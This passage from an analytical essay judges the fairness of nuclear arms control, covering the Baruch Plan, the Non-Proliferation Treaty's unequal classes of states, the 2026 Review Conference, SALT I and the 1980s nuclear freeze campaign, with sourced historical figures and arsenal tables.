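| Baruch's order, after disposal of the bombs | Experienced bomb-makers and any Authority plants on its soil | Any Authority plants on its soil |
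| Gromyko's order, after disposal of the bombs but before controls | Experienced bomb-makers, factories and the fuel from the old bombs | A secret bomb project and a larger army |

Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States could still have built new bombs, but it would have had no way of knowing whether it needed to. In 1947 the American delegate argued that the real danger was the nuclear fuel left over from dismantled weapons, and the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons. The two delegations also could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

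No treaty could have removed the skill of the people who had built the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report reassured Americans by arguing that much of their superiority came from practical experience of running the plants, which the early disclosures would hardly reveal. So the United States would have kept some of its lead even under a completed plan, though the lead would have shrunk as the Authority's international staff learned the same work.

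### Whether fairer staging could have saved the plan

The stages could have been ordered more fairly. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs when the uranium survey began and kept the few it had (fewer than 20 as late as 1947) until controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a change like this would have been enough. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, each probably sufficient to defeat the plan. One was the order of stages. Another was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have given them a list of targets in the Soviet Union. Better timing could have postponed that danger but not removed it. The changes they think might have led to agreement are remote, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two powers already being equal in both atomic and conventional arms.

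There is also good evidence that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a private conversation in October 1946 in which a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control. Lindsay concluded that a halt to American bomb production would not bring the Soviet Union to accept inspection. (One conversation and one late recollection are not much on their own, but they fit what Stalin was doing at the time.)

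The Soviet position shifted slightly. In November 1946 Molotov proposed, and Stalin approved, a call for permanent international control under the Security Council, with its own inspectors. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared plants but almost nothing on hidden ones. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, which required a coherent alternative. Holloway does not take the 1946 cables as a sign that Stalin thought agreement possible or even desirable. This seems right, especially since a Soviet scientific adviser had just warned Molotov that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification.

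According to the Department of Energy's account, the Americans did not consider conceding anything on the staged handover. Wu suggests that they overestimated how long they could wait, because they expected a Soviet bomb to take 5 to 25 years. The Soviet Union had one about three years after the talks began.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. Soviet officials certainly gave that reason, and their objection to the order of the plan's stages had merit. It is less clear that this was why they refused, since a government determined to have its own bomb would have had to find an objection to even the fairest plan. A fairer order of stages would probably not have changed Stalin's answer, but it would have made his motives much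 easier to judge.

### The five tests

The plan passes the test of free consent, because the Soviet Union could refuse it and did. Some Americans wanted to impose it by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the plan, but the government did not adopt the idea.

The plan does worse on fair procedure. The United States wrote the proposal, and the Commission that would decide when each stage was complete had a majority that reliably sided with the United States. The condition for ending the American monopoly was also vague. Baruch had said that the treaty should fix the stages, but by 1948 the Commission still had no schedule. A US Senate committee reported that year that no great power would let others send its troops into action without its consent, yet in 1946 Baruch had asked the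 Soviet Union to give up much the same protection, which the veto provided.

Whether the plan's burdens were fair depends on the stage. Under the final arrangement, the United States would have given up more, since it alone had atomic weapons. The Soviet Union would have received some compensation through peaceful atomic energy and freedom from the threat of American atomic attack. During the transition, however, the Soviet Union would have carried most of the burden, with no assurance of when that would end.

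The plan also has a mixed result on the test of benefit. If completed, it would very likely have been better for both populations than the arms race that followed, which had left the two powers with more than 10,000 nuclear warheads between them by 1959. If it had stalled halfway, the Soviet Union would have been exposed and still without a bomb, which was worse than having no agreement. The order of steps Baruch proposed left the choice between these outcomes largely to the United States.

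The plan never came into force, so no one can say whether the United States would have kept its promises. Its recent record with Britain was not encouraging. During the war, the two countries had agreed to keep working together on atomic energy after it ended, and in November 1945 Truman accepted the principle of "full and effective cooperation". The following April he told the British that this covered only basic science, not help with building plants. That summer Congress prohibited the exchange of information on industrial uses with any foreign country until it was satisfied that international safeguards were working. Under the same law, a future treaty on atomic control would override the prohibition, but the Soviet Union would still have had to rely on an undated promise from a government that had just narrowed its commitment to Britain.

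## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb before the Baruch talks ended, and Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little, but both wanted to keep any more countries from getting the bomb. Together with the other members of a disarmament committee in Geneva, they negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It now has 191 parties.

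Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only the United States, Russia (in the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it is able to build nuclear weapons. South Africa, which had built six bombs in secret, dismantled them before it joined in 1991.

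| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them | Must not receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them |
| III | Have no duty to accept inspection | Must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| IV | Have the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and must help others to develop it if they can | Have the same right, and a claim to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge |
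| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Have the same duty, but no nuclear weapons to give up |

The treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon states from having any nuclear weapons but doesn't limit how many the five may have. Baruch had proposed much the same inequality as a transition. Under the NPT, it lasts until the five carry out Article VI. The world's arsenals grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986 without breaking any numerical limit in the treaty.

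### What the non-nuclear states obtained

In November 1965 the UN General Assembly resolved, by 93 votes to none, that the treaty should be a step towards disarmament and contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The American draft of that August had no disarmament clause. *Law as discursive resource* (Hamidi 2019) quotes the American delegate William Foster telling the Geneva committee that neither the treaty nor disarmament measures should wait for the other.

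The non-aligned members of the committee won Article VI, but it included no specific steps, and India failed to get a timetable. The non-nuclear states also won Article IV, with its "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and a promise in Article V to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for large construction projects. Ethiopia had worried that a ban on such explosions would hold back its development, but in the end nobody found them very useful. Other clauses provided for review conferences, a right to withdraw and a first term of 25 years.

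The non-nuclear states did not get inspections of the five nuclear-weapon states, a body to monitor disarmament, or a binding promise that the five would never use nuclear weapons against them. The treaty fell some way short of the balance the General Assembly had asked for, and a quarter of the UN's members voted against it or abstained in 1968, according to Pretorius and Sauer's *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (2022).

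Non-nuclear states, as well as the superpowers, helped establish the two classes. Ireland had promoted the distinction at the UN since 1958 because it thought each new nuclear power would make disarmament harder. In Geneva, Poland denied that non-nuclear status was discriminatory, and Sweden and Brazil called themselves "non-nuclear powers". Hamidi argues that by taking pride in the category, these states helped entrench the hierarchy they disliked.

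### The charge of nuclear apartheid

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, brought the word "apartheid" into the dispute. Hamidi quotes him as saying that countries with civil nuclear programmes could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid", but not one that held back their peaceful use of nuclear technology. The original complaint was therefore as much about reactors and fuel plants as about bombs. Trivedi also objected to an unofficial third class, the non-nuclear states protected by a nuclear-armed ally. India, which had no such ally, refused to sign the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful.

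Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, applied the charge to weapons in "Against Nuclear Apartheid" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1998), a few months after India openly tested nuclear weapons. Singh argued that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the five arsenals permanent, so India could no longer wait for disarmament. He wrote that much of the world lived under nuclear protection, while India had a nuclear-armed China on one side and Pakistan on the other. He asked why deterrence would not work for India if it kept the peace for the West.

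The five can hardly answer that question without claiming to be safer owners than India, and they would need evidence. But Singh's argument supports admitting India to the privileged class better than it supports equality. Hamidi points out that India later sought American recognition as a nuclear-weapon state and settled for being called a "responsible" one. Admitting India as a sixth member would not have changed the position of the more than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states.

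### Article VI and the arsenals

Most non-nuclear states base their complaint on Article VI, which Pretorius and Sauer say can be read in two ways. The five nuclear-weapon states can say that they promised only to negotiate and never agreed to a date, while most other parties say that the five promised to disarm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states are obliged to pursue such negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The opinion is not binding, but it makes the narrower reading hard to defend.

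The table gives estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026). The military stockpile leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Total with retired warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
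| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is down by more than four fifths from its peak in 1986, which is the best evidence that the five nuclear-weapon states have taken disarmament seriously. But the United States and Russia made nearly all of these cuts, either through deals with each other or on their own. According to *The Road to Prohibition* (Egeland, 2017), no multilateral negotiation has directly led to the dismantling of a single warhead.

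The total number of warheads fell by 54 during 2025, but the stockpile available for use rose by 131 (some of this may reflect revised estimates). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the total will soon start to rise too. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, France ordered an increase in its arsenal the next month, and Britain plans one. China is expanding fastest, though even with 1,000 warheads it would have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia. China thus trails the leaders of the privileged class, but the treaty leaves it free to catch up, a freedom it denies to India and Brazil.

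### Arguments for the inequality

Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, argues in an essay for the Hudson Institute that fairness is the wrong standard for nuclear weapons. Because the weapons could destroy civilization, he considers an unfair arrangement that prevents this a perfectly good solution, and he sees no improvement in letting more countries have them. He also thinks the critics contradict themselves. If the weapons are useless, as many advocates of disarmament say, states without them are missing nothing, and if they are useful, it is understandable that their owners keep them.

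The first argument is convincing against a country that wants a bomb for the sake of equality. It is much less convincing against one that wants the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to have fewer bombs, because that fairer outcome might also be safer. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a weapon can be useful to its owner and dangerous to everyone else, which is roughly what the states without nuclear weapons complain about.

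Ford has argued elsewhere that non-nuclear states gain most from their neighbours' restraint. If five neighbouring countries could each build a bomb and all joined the treaty, each would give up one arsenal and avoid facing four others. A state like the United States gains less from their restraint, because it can deter a new nuclear power with its own weapons. On this view, non-nuclear states did not give up the bomb as a favour to the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, and they would have reason to stay in the treaty even if those five never disarmed.

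Countries benefit when their neighbours also give up nuclear weapons, which probably explains why so many joined the treaty. This argument works badly for India, because the treaty allowed China, its most powerful neighbour, to keep nuclear weapons. It also cannot justify the arsenals that the five recognised nuclear states keep, because Brazil would benefit just as much from Argentina's restraint if the American arsenal were a tenth of its size.

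The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, offered a more demanding defence in "The Logic of Inequality" (1985). He argued that unequal possession can be justified if a wider spread would be more dangerous for everyone, but only if the states with weapons meet certain conditions. His book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) gives five maxims for such states, which can serve as the conditions:

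- Use nuclear weapons only for self-defence, which is a just but limited cause.
- Never treat them as normal weapons.
- Minimize harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

All five nuclear-weapon states describe their arsenals as defensive. But Russia has made nuclear threats while invading Ukraine, as the European Union complained at the treaty's 2026 Review Conference. A threat that discourages others from helping the victim of an invasion is not self-defence, so at least one of the five fails the condition about self-defence.

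The rule against treating nuclear weapons as normal has the best record, because no state has used one in war since 1945. Some recent developments make the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons less clear. Russia has fired conventionally armed Oreshnik missiles, which can also carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine, and the United States plans to add new shorter-range weapons.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far the five nuclear-weapon states try to spare innocent people, because their targeting plans are secret. But a large nuclear war would harm people in countries that had no part in it, however carefully the combatants chose their targets. Between 120 and 150 states attended each of the conferences that Norway, Mexico and Austria held on these effects. The five boycotted the first two, calling the subject a distraction from the NPT.

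The record on near-term risk is mixed. The United States and Russia have had crisis hotlines and inspections for decades, which probably helped. But SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads remain on high alert and reports that some nuclear-armed states have lost channels for talking to each other in a crisis.

Reliance on nuclear weapons fell for about two decades after the Cold War and is now growing again, so by Nye's standard the two classes of states were easier to defend in 2000 than they are now. Reducing this reliance matters most to the entrenchment objection because it is the only one of Nye's five conditions that would make the inequality temporary.

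### Whether the treaty reduced proliferation

Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the cut-off date and still have them: Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. President John Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The treaty may not be the reason the number stayed lower, because countries that never wanted a bomb were also the most likely to sign.

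A hypothetical example shows how comparing treaty members with non-members can mislead. Suppose 80 countries have little interest in the bomb and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying to build one, while 20 are tempted and each has a 20 per cent chance. If 78 of the first group and 10 of the second join a treaty that has no effect, about 3 per cent of members will try to build a bomb, compared with 17 per cent of non-members.

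Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members and non-members with similar inclinations. Countries that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, though countries equally inclined to join treaties may still differ in their interest in nuclear weapons. Few countries have ever tried to build them, so a few cases can also change the result considerably. On balance, it seems likely that the treaty prevented some proliferation, but it is harder to say how much.

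### Whether unfairness changes what states do

A treaty can work and still lose support because its members think it unfair. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, identifies four main grievances. Only some states are protected by nuclear weapons, either their own or an ally's. The IAEA monitors non-proliferation, but nobody monitors disarmament. Inspections are compulsory for non-nuclear states but voluntary for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The states that supply nuclear technology have been narrowing the right to use it for peaceful purposes.

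The fourth grievance arises because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The more fully suppliers honour Article IV, the more countries will be close to having a weapon. The United States has therefore urged some partners to buy fuel rather than make it. The United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment permanently. South Korea resented being asked to forgo enrichment, because Japan, another American ally, was allowed to enrich.

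Tannenwald argues that such grievances affect behaviour. Non-nuclear states that support the treaty have refused stricter inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and shared fuel plants. She finds strong evidence that they refused because the new duties seemed unfair, not because they thought the measures would fail. Countries with no interest in a bomb make the same complaints as those that want one, so the complaints can't all be excuses. But some of these countries have commercial reasons to resist, as South Korea did when it wanted to export nuclear technology, and Tannenwald acknowledges that economic and security interests may explain part of the reluctance.

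In a commentary for the Hiroshima Report, Harald Müller, who directed a large research project on arms control norms in Frankfurt, compares two disputes over export controls and stricter inspections. Western countries resolved theirs by agreeing on rules, but the dispute between Western and non-aligned countries has blocked nearly every attempt to strengthen the treaty. Müller attributes the difference to a much wider gap between Western and non-aligned ideas of justice. The comparison supports his explanation but does not prove it, because the Western countries were also allies and trading partners, which must have made agreement easier.

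Müller also reports that the review conferences of 1995, 2000 and 2010 spelled out what Article VI requires, which eased the conflict over inequality but by no means ended it. The conferences agreed on 13 steps in 2000 and 64 in 2010, but the five nuclear-weapon states did not carry out many of them.

The treatment of India made matters worse. The United States agreed in 2005 to sell it civil nuclear technology, and the other main suppliers later waived their rules to allow this. India got much of what Article IV offers while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. This must have seemed unfair to countries that had given up the bomb to get the technology.

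### The ban treaty and the question of leaving

Egeland finds that non-nuclear states responded to their frustrations by creating new forums for discussing disarmament. He counts three waves, in 1975 to 1978, 1991 to 1999 and 2013 to 2017, each following a crisis in the legitimacy of the nuclear order. The forums gave these states recognition and a chance to protest, which made the unequal order more acceptable without making it more equal. If he is right, a say in decisions can be poor compensation for a trailing state, because the leading states can grant it while giving up almost nothing.

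Egeland thought the third wave might be different. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons without exempting any class of states. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires an international authority to verify that a state has irreversibly eliminated its weapons programme. It also provides for a deadline by which members must remove any foreign nuclear weapons from their territory. The NPT has nothing comparable. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the treaty's first review conference, which ended in December 2026, agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

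Pretorius and Sauer think non-nuclear states could now go further and leave the NPT. They judge an institution by whether it keeps to its own rules, whether it delivers what its members believed they had agreed to, and whether members' actions show their consent. In their view the NPT does so badly on all three that leaving would be legitimate. They have in mind a large group of states that accept inspections and belong to the ban treaty or to a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. These states would be leaving in protest against the five nuclear-weapon states, unlike North Korea, which left in 2003 and went on to build a bomb.

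Their critics reply that by leaving, these states would give up Article VI, their main legal hold over the five, and that the NPT might collapse. Pretorius and Sauer expect little proliferation if it did, because most members would stay non-nuclear and could move their inspection agreements to another treaty. This seems too optimistic, since even one new nuclear state can lead its neighbours to seek weapons too, and the countries nearby would suffer first. Pretorius and Sauer concede that hardly any government supports leaving, probably because governments benefit from their neighbours' restraint. Their argument is more convincing as a case that non-nuclear states would be entitled to leave than as advice to do so.

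### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, for the third conference in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft to a decision.

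Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 also broke down over a single regional issue, so the latest failure should not be blamed directly on the treaty's two classes. Their influence is clearer in the drafting. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed bitterly about Ukraine, Iran and each other's arsenals, yet Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the final draft dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and a call for a new American-Russian treaty.

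The final draft gave more space to crisis communications and other ways of avoiding accidental war. These measures are worthwhile, but they would not have required the five to give up any weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned afterwards that the five were wrong to assume other states would keep to the bargain if the five did not.

### The five tests

The treaty does fairly well on free consent. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and most of the countries that joined had good reasons of their own. Exceptions include South Korea, which ratified in 1975 under American and Canadian pressure. States are less free to leave than to join, because the United States has pushed for sanctions and other penalties against those that withdraw.

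The drafting process was fairer than the treaty's unequal terms suggest, since non-nuclear states took part and won several articles. But the cut-off date can justify only halting the spread of weapons, not a permanent difference in rights. Article VI is too vague to establish when a state has broken it, and the exception for India treated similar cases differently.

The treaty burdens non-nuclear states very unevenly. A country that never wanted a bomb gives up little, and access to peaceful nuclear technology and its neighbours' restraint may well make up for it. A country with a nuclear-armed rival and no protector gives up much more, and the treaty offers it little extra in return.

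If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right that the treaty reduced proliferation, it passes the test of benefit for most of its members, though India could reasonably think itself better off outside it. At least some improvements to the treaty also seem to have been feasible. The five nuclear-weapon states could have accepted a body to monitor their disarmament without giving up any warheads before they were ready, but they have rejected proposals for one ever since.

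The treaty does worst on whether its members keep their promises. Non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons when they joined, and nearly all of them have complied under inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states made deep cuts after the Cold War, then let the disarmament steps agreed in 2000 and 2010 lapse, and are now modernizing or enlarging their arsenals. Tannenwald argues that the inequality could be legitimate only if it is temporary, and that its end "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". More than half a century after the treaty came into force, the five have not agreed to any date or condition for ending the inequality.

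## The nuclear freeze campaign and the dispute over who was ahead

The NPT did not limit the size of the superpowers' arsenals, but in 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began to negotiate limits. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known as SALT I. One restricted defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, was a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Its text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both sides from starting new land-based silos after 1 July 1972 and let each keep the submarine launch tubes it had in service or under construction.

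The numbers, from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, were plainly unequal.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |

To add submarine tubes, a side had to scrap the same number of older launchers, so the totals could not rise. The Soviet total was 38 per cent larger than the American one. (Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, put it ten launchers lower.)

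The United States could accept this because the agreement counted only launchers. It did not limit warheads, and according to *SALT Treaties*, the United States had developed missiles with several independently targeted warheads five years before the Soviet Union. The agreement also left out bombers, of which the United States had many more, and British and French submarines. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, objected to the omission of the allied submarines. He said the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 missile submarines for the United States and its allies together, nine more than the Americans had, and would build more of its own if the allies went further. In his view, the higher Soviet limit "only partially compensates" for the American advantage in submarines, which included bases abroad. So the Soviet Union also claimed to be behind, although it had more launchers. The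 Americans rejected his statement twice.

According to an analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), Americans disagreed about the result because supporters compared the limits with the forces they expected after five years without an agreement, while critics looked at the terms themselves. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) gives figures for the supporters' case. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles in five years, whereas the next American submarine could not be ready before 1978. If the Soviet Union had also kept all its silos, it would have had at least 2,618 launchers to the American 1,710, a lead of 53 per cent. On that forecast, the unequal freeze protected the United States, which had fewer launchers.

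### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a critic of SALT I, knew that he could not defeat it. Only two senators voted against the agreement. Arms Control Wonk (2009) describes how he instead proposed an amendment that few colleagues could oppose. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for" the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration backed him to win over hardline critics, according to an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

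The amendment did not change the Interim Agreement, but it made equality the standard for the next agreement. The military wanted more immediate action. In *The United States and SALT* (1979), an American Archive of Public Broadcasting film made while the Senate was considering the next treaty, the officer who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972 recalled that the imbalance worried him deeply. He supported the Interim Agreement because President Nixon had promised to modernize American forces, which the agreement allowed.

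The next treaty, SALT II, limited each side to 2,250 launchers, including bombers, which would have required the Soviet Union to cut far more than the United States. President Jimmy Carter signed it in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to suspend work on it. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, was highly critical of the treaty and never asked the Senate to take it up again.

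### Forsberg's proposal

In 1979, several American peace groups were campaigning for the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons unilaterally. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in arms control who had worked at SIPRI, thought both superpowers should stop building them. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told the groups most Americans would agree to a halt if it applied to both sides. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980 and became the freeze campaign's founding text.

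According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the proposal would have stopped both sides from making uranium and plutonium for weapons, testing or assembling warheads, and testing, producing or deploying nuclear missiles and new nuclear bombers. Each side could repair its weapons or replace them with others of the same type, but not improve them. The proposal did not restrict air defences or anti-submarine weapons unless they were nuclear.

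Forsberg had two reasons for acting then. First, the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would have almost the same effect as a common ceiling and would not entrench a leader. Second, both sides were moving towards "counterforce" weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them at the first warning, which may be false. Her *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* (1982) argued that a complete halt would preserve parity and stop the move towards counterforce weapons. The United States was developing three such missiles, the MX, Trident II and Pershing II. But as Harold Feiveson and a co-author pointed out in *Physics Today*, the Soviet Union had begun deploying accurate missiles with several warheads years earlier.

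Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress on 10 March 1982. It said the two governments should "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" and then negotiate major reductions. This was more cautious than the campaign's call for an immediate halt, since it left the date to the negotiators.

### The administration's reply

Reagan answered on 31 March that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority". Richard Burt, a State Department official, gave the details in an interview reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, a collection of press reports from 1982. The Soviet Union had 600 intermediate-range missiles that could hit American allies, and the United States had nothing equivalent. The Soviet Union also had a new generation of intercontinental missiles that threatened American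 silos. The largest, the SS-18, carried ten warheads. Burt was making the entrenchment objection on behalf of a superpower when he said the United States could not let such disadvantages continue "in perpetuity".

He also argued that the Soviet Union was negotiating over missiles in Europe only because NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy its own, and that a freeze would remove that incentive by cancelling the deployment. Edwin Meese, Reagan's counsellor, compared a Soviet offer to stop deploying missiles in Europe to a football team's asking to freeze the score when it leads 50 to 0. *Time* magazine thought this somewhat overstated, because NATO had aircraft and submarine missiles that partly offset the Soviet lead.

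The age of each side's weapons also mattered. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that the Soviet Union had modernized its forces more recently, so American weapons would become unreliable sooner. Soviet air defences could also keep improving while the United States kept the same old bombers. A freeze would then have favoured the Soviet Union more each year, even if neither side cheated.

The administration supported a rival resolution by Jackson and Senator John Warner, which called for a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to "equal and sharply reduced levels", so both could go on building until then.

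The campaign had reasonable answers to most of this. It argued that crews could keep old bombers and missiles working for decades by replacing parts, and that foreseeable air defences would not stop a devastating retaliation. When critics persisted, the House of Representatives added air defences to its own version of the freeze. Hatfield pointed out that a testing ban would reduce Soviet confidence in a first strike, which depends on accuracy. He answered the objection about incentives by saying that a freight train has to stop before it can reverse. This was the campaign's weakest answer, because it explains why a halt might come first but not why a government satisfied with its position would then agree to cut.

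The two countries had earlier held the opposite positions. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number and characteristics of strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused because this would have kept it inferior. It then built the force that was counted under SALT I. By 1982 the United States was planning to expand, with a modernization programme costing about 180 billion dollars over six years. In both cases, the government that called the freeze unfair had the larger programme still to build. The complaint may still have been sincere, but this suggests that governments judged a freeze by their own plans at least as much as by the current balance.

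### How each side could be called ahead

The press figures that the Congressional Research Service collected show how much the answer depended on what one counted.

| Measure, 1982 | United States | Soviet Union | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads | 9,208 | 7,000 | United States, by 32% |
| Warheads on missiles only | about 7,500 | about 7,500 | Neither |
| Missiles and bombers | 1,944 | 2,498 | Soviet Union, by 28% |
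| Missiles only | about 1,700 | about 2,400 | Soviet Union, by 41% |
| Missile payload (million pounds) | 3.4 | 11.8 | Soviet Union, 3.5 times as much |

These estimates come from different officials and do not quite match; some put the Soviet total nearer 8,000 warheads. The order reverses because each American missile or bomber carried an average of 4.7 warheads, compared with 2.8 for each Soviet one.

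Which measure matters depends on what one fears, so counting alone cannot settle it. If the fear is a surprise attack on missile silos, the Soviet Union was well ahead, because it had more warheads for each enemy land-based missile. Its 308 SS-18s carried 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each of the 1,052 American land-based missiles. The United States kept only 22 per cent of its warheads on land, or about 2,000, which was fewer than one and a half for each of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles.

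If each side had lost all its land-based missiles, the United States would still have had about 7,200 warheads on submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union, which kept 72 per cent of its warheads on land, would have had only about 2,000. By this measure the United States was far ahead, although an attack could also have destroyed submarines in port and bombers on the ground. The administration's supporters replied that the surviving American weapons were too inaccurate to hit protected military targets, so a president could have used them only against cities, which would invite Soviet attacks on American cities.

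Reagan seems to have been right that the Soviet Union had an advantage in heavy land-based missiles, but wrong to call it general superiority. The freeze campaign's claim of rough parity was more accurate for the two arsenals overall. Still, each side led in some types of weapons, and a freeze would have preserved those leads.

Demanding equal levels left the same problem, because somebody still had to choose what would be equal. In May 1982 Reagan proposed a limit of 5,000 missile warheads for each side, with no more than 2,500 on land, and officials spoke of a limit of about 850 missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to remove more than half its land-based warheads, while the United States was already under that limit. The Soviet Union would also have given up about 1,550 missiles and the United States 850. The plan left bombers, where the Americans led, largely for later. There was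 a good reason to start with land-based missiles, which were the most useful in a first strike, but the proposal imposed equality mainly in the categories where it suited the United States.

### Votes and polls

Freeze resolutions were on 28 state and local ballots in November 1982 and passed on 25. According to Time's *Despite ballot-box appeal, the antinuke movement is worried*, nearly a third of the American electorate could vote on one. The New Jersey question, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, asked voters to support a "mutual, verifiable halt" and to spend the savings on "human needs and tax reduction", but not to judge who was ahead.

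That month more than 100 countries also voted for freeze proposals at the United Nations, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.N. backs N-arms freeze*. Most of them had no nuclear weapons, so a freeze between the superpowers would have made them somewhat safer without requiring them to give anything up.

Polls that described the freeze as mutual and verifiable found large majorities in favour. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 per cent in favour and 18 per cent against. Even among evangelicals, a fairly conservative group, 60 per cent supported "an immediate, verifiable freeze", 18 per cent opposed it and 22 per cent gave no opinion, according to a poll reported in *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (Christianity Today, 1983).

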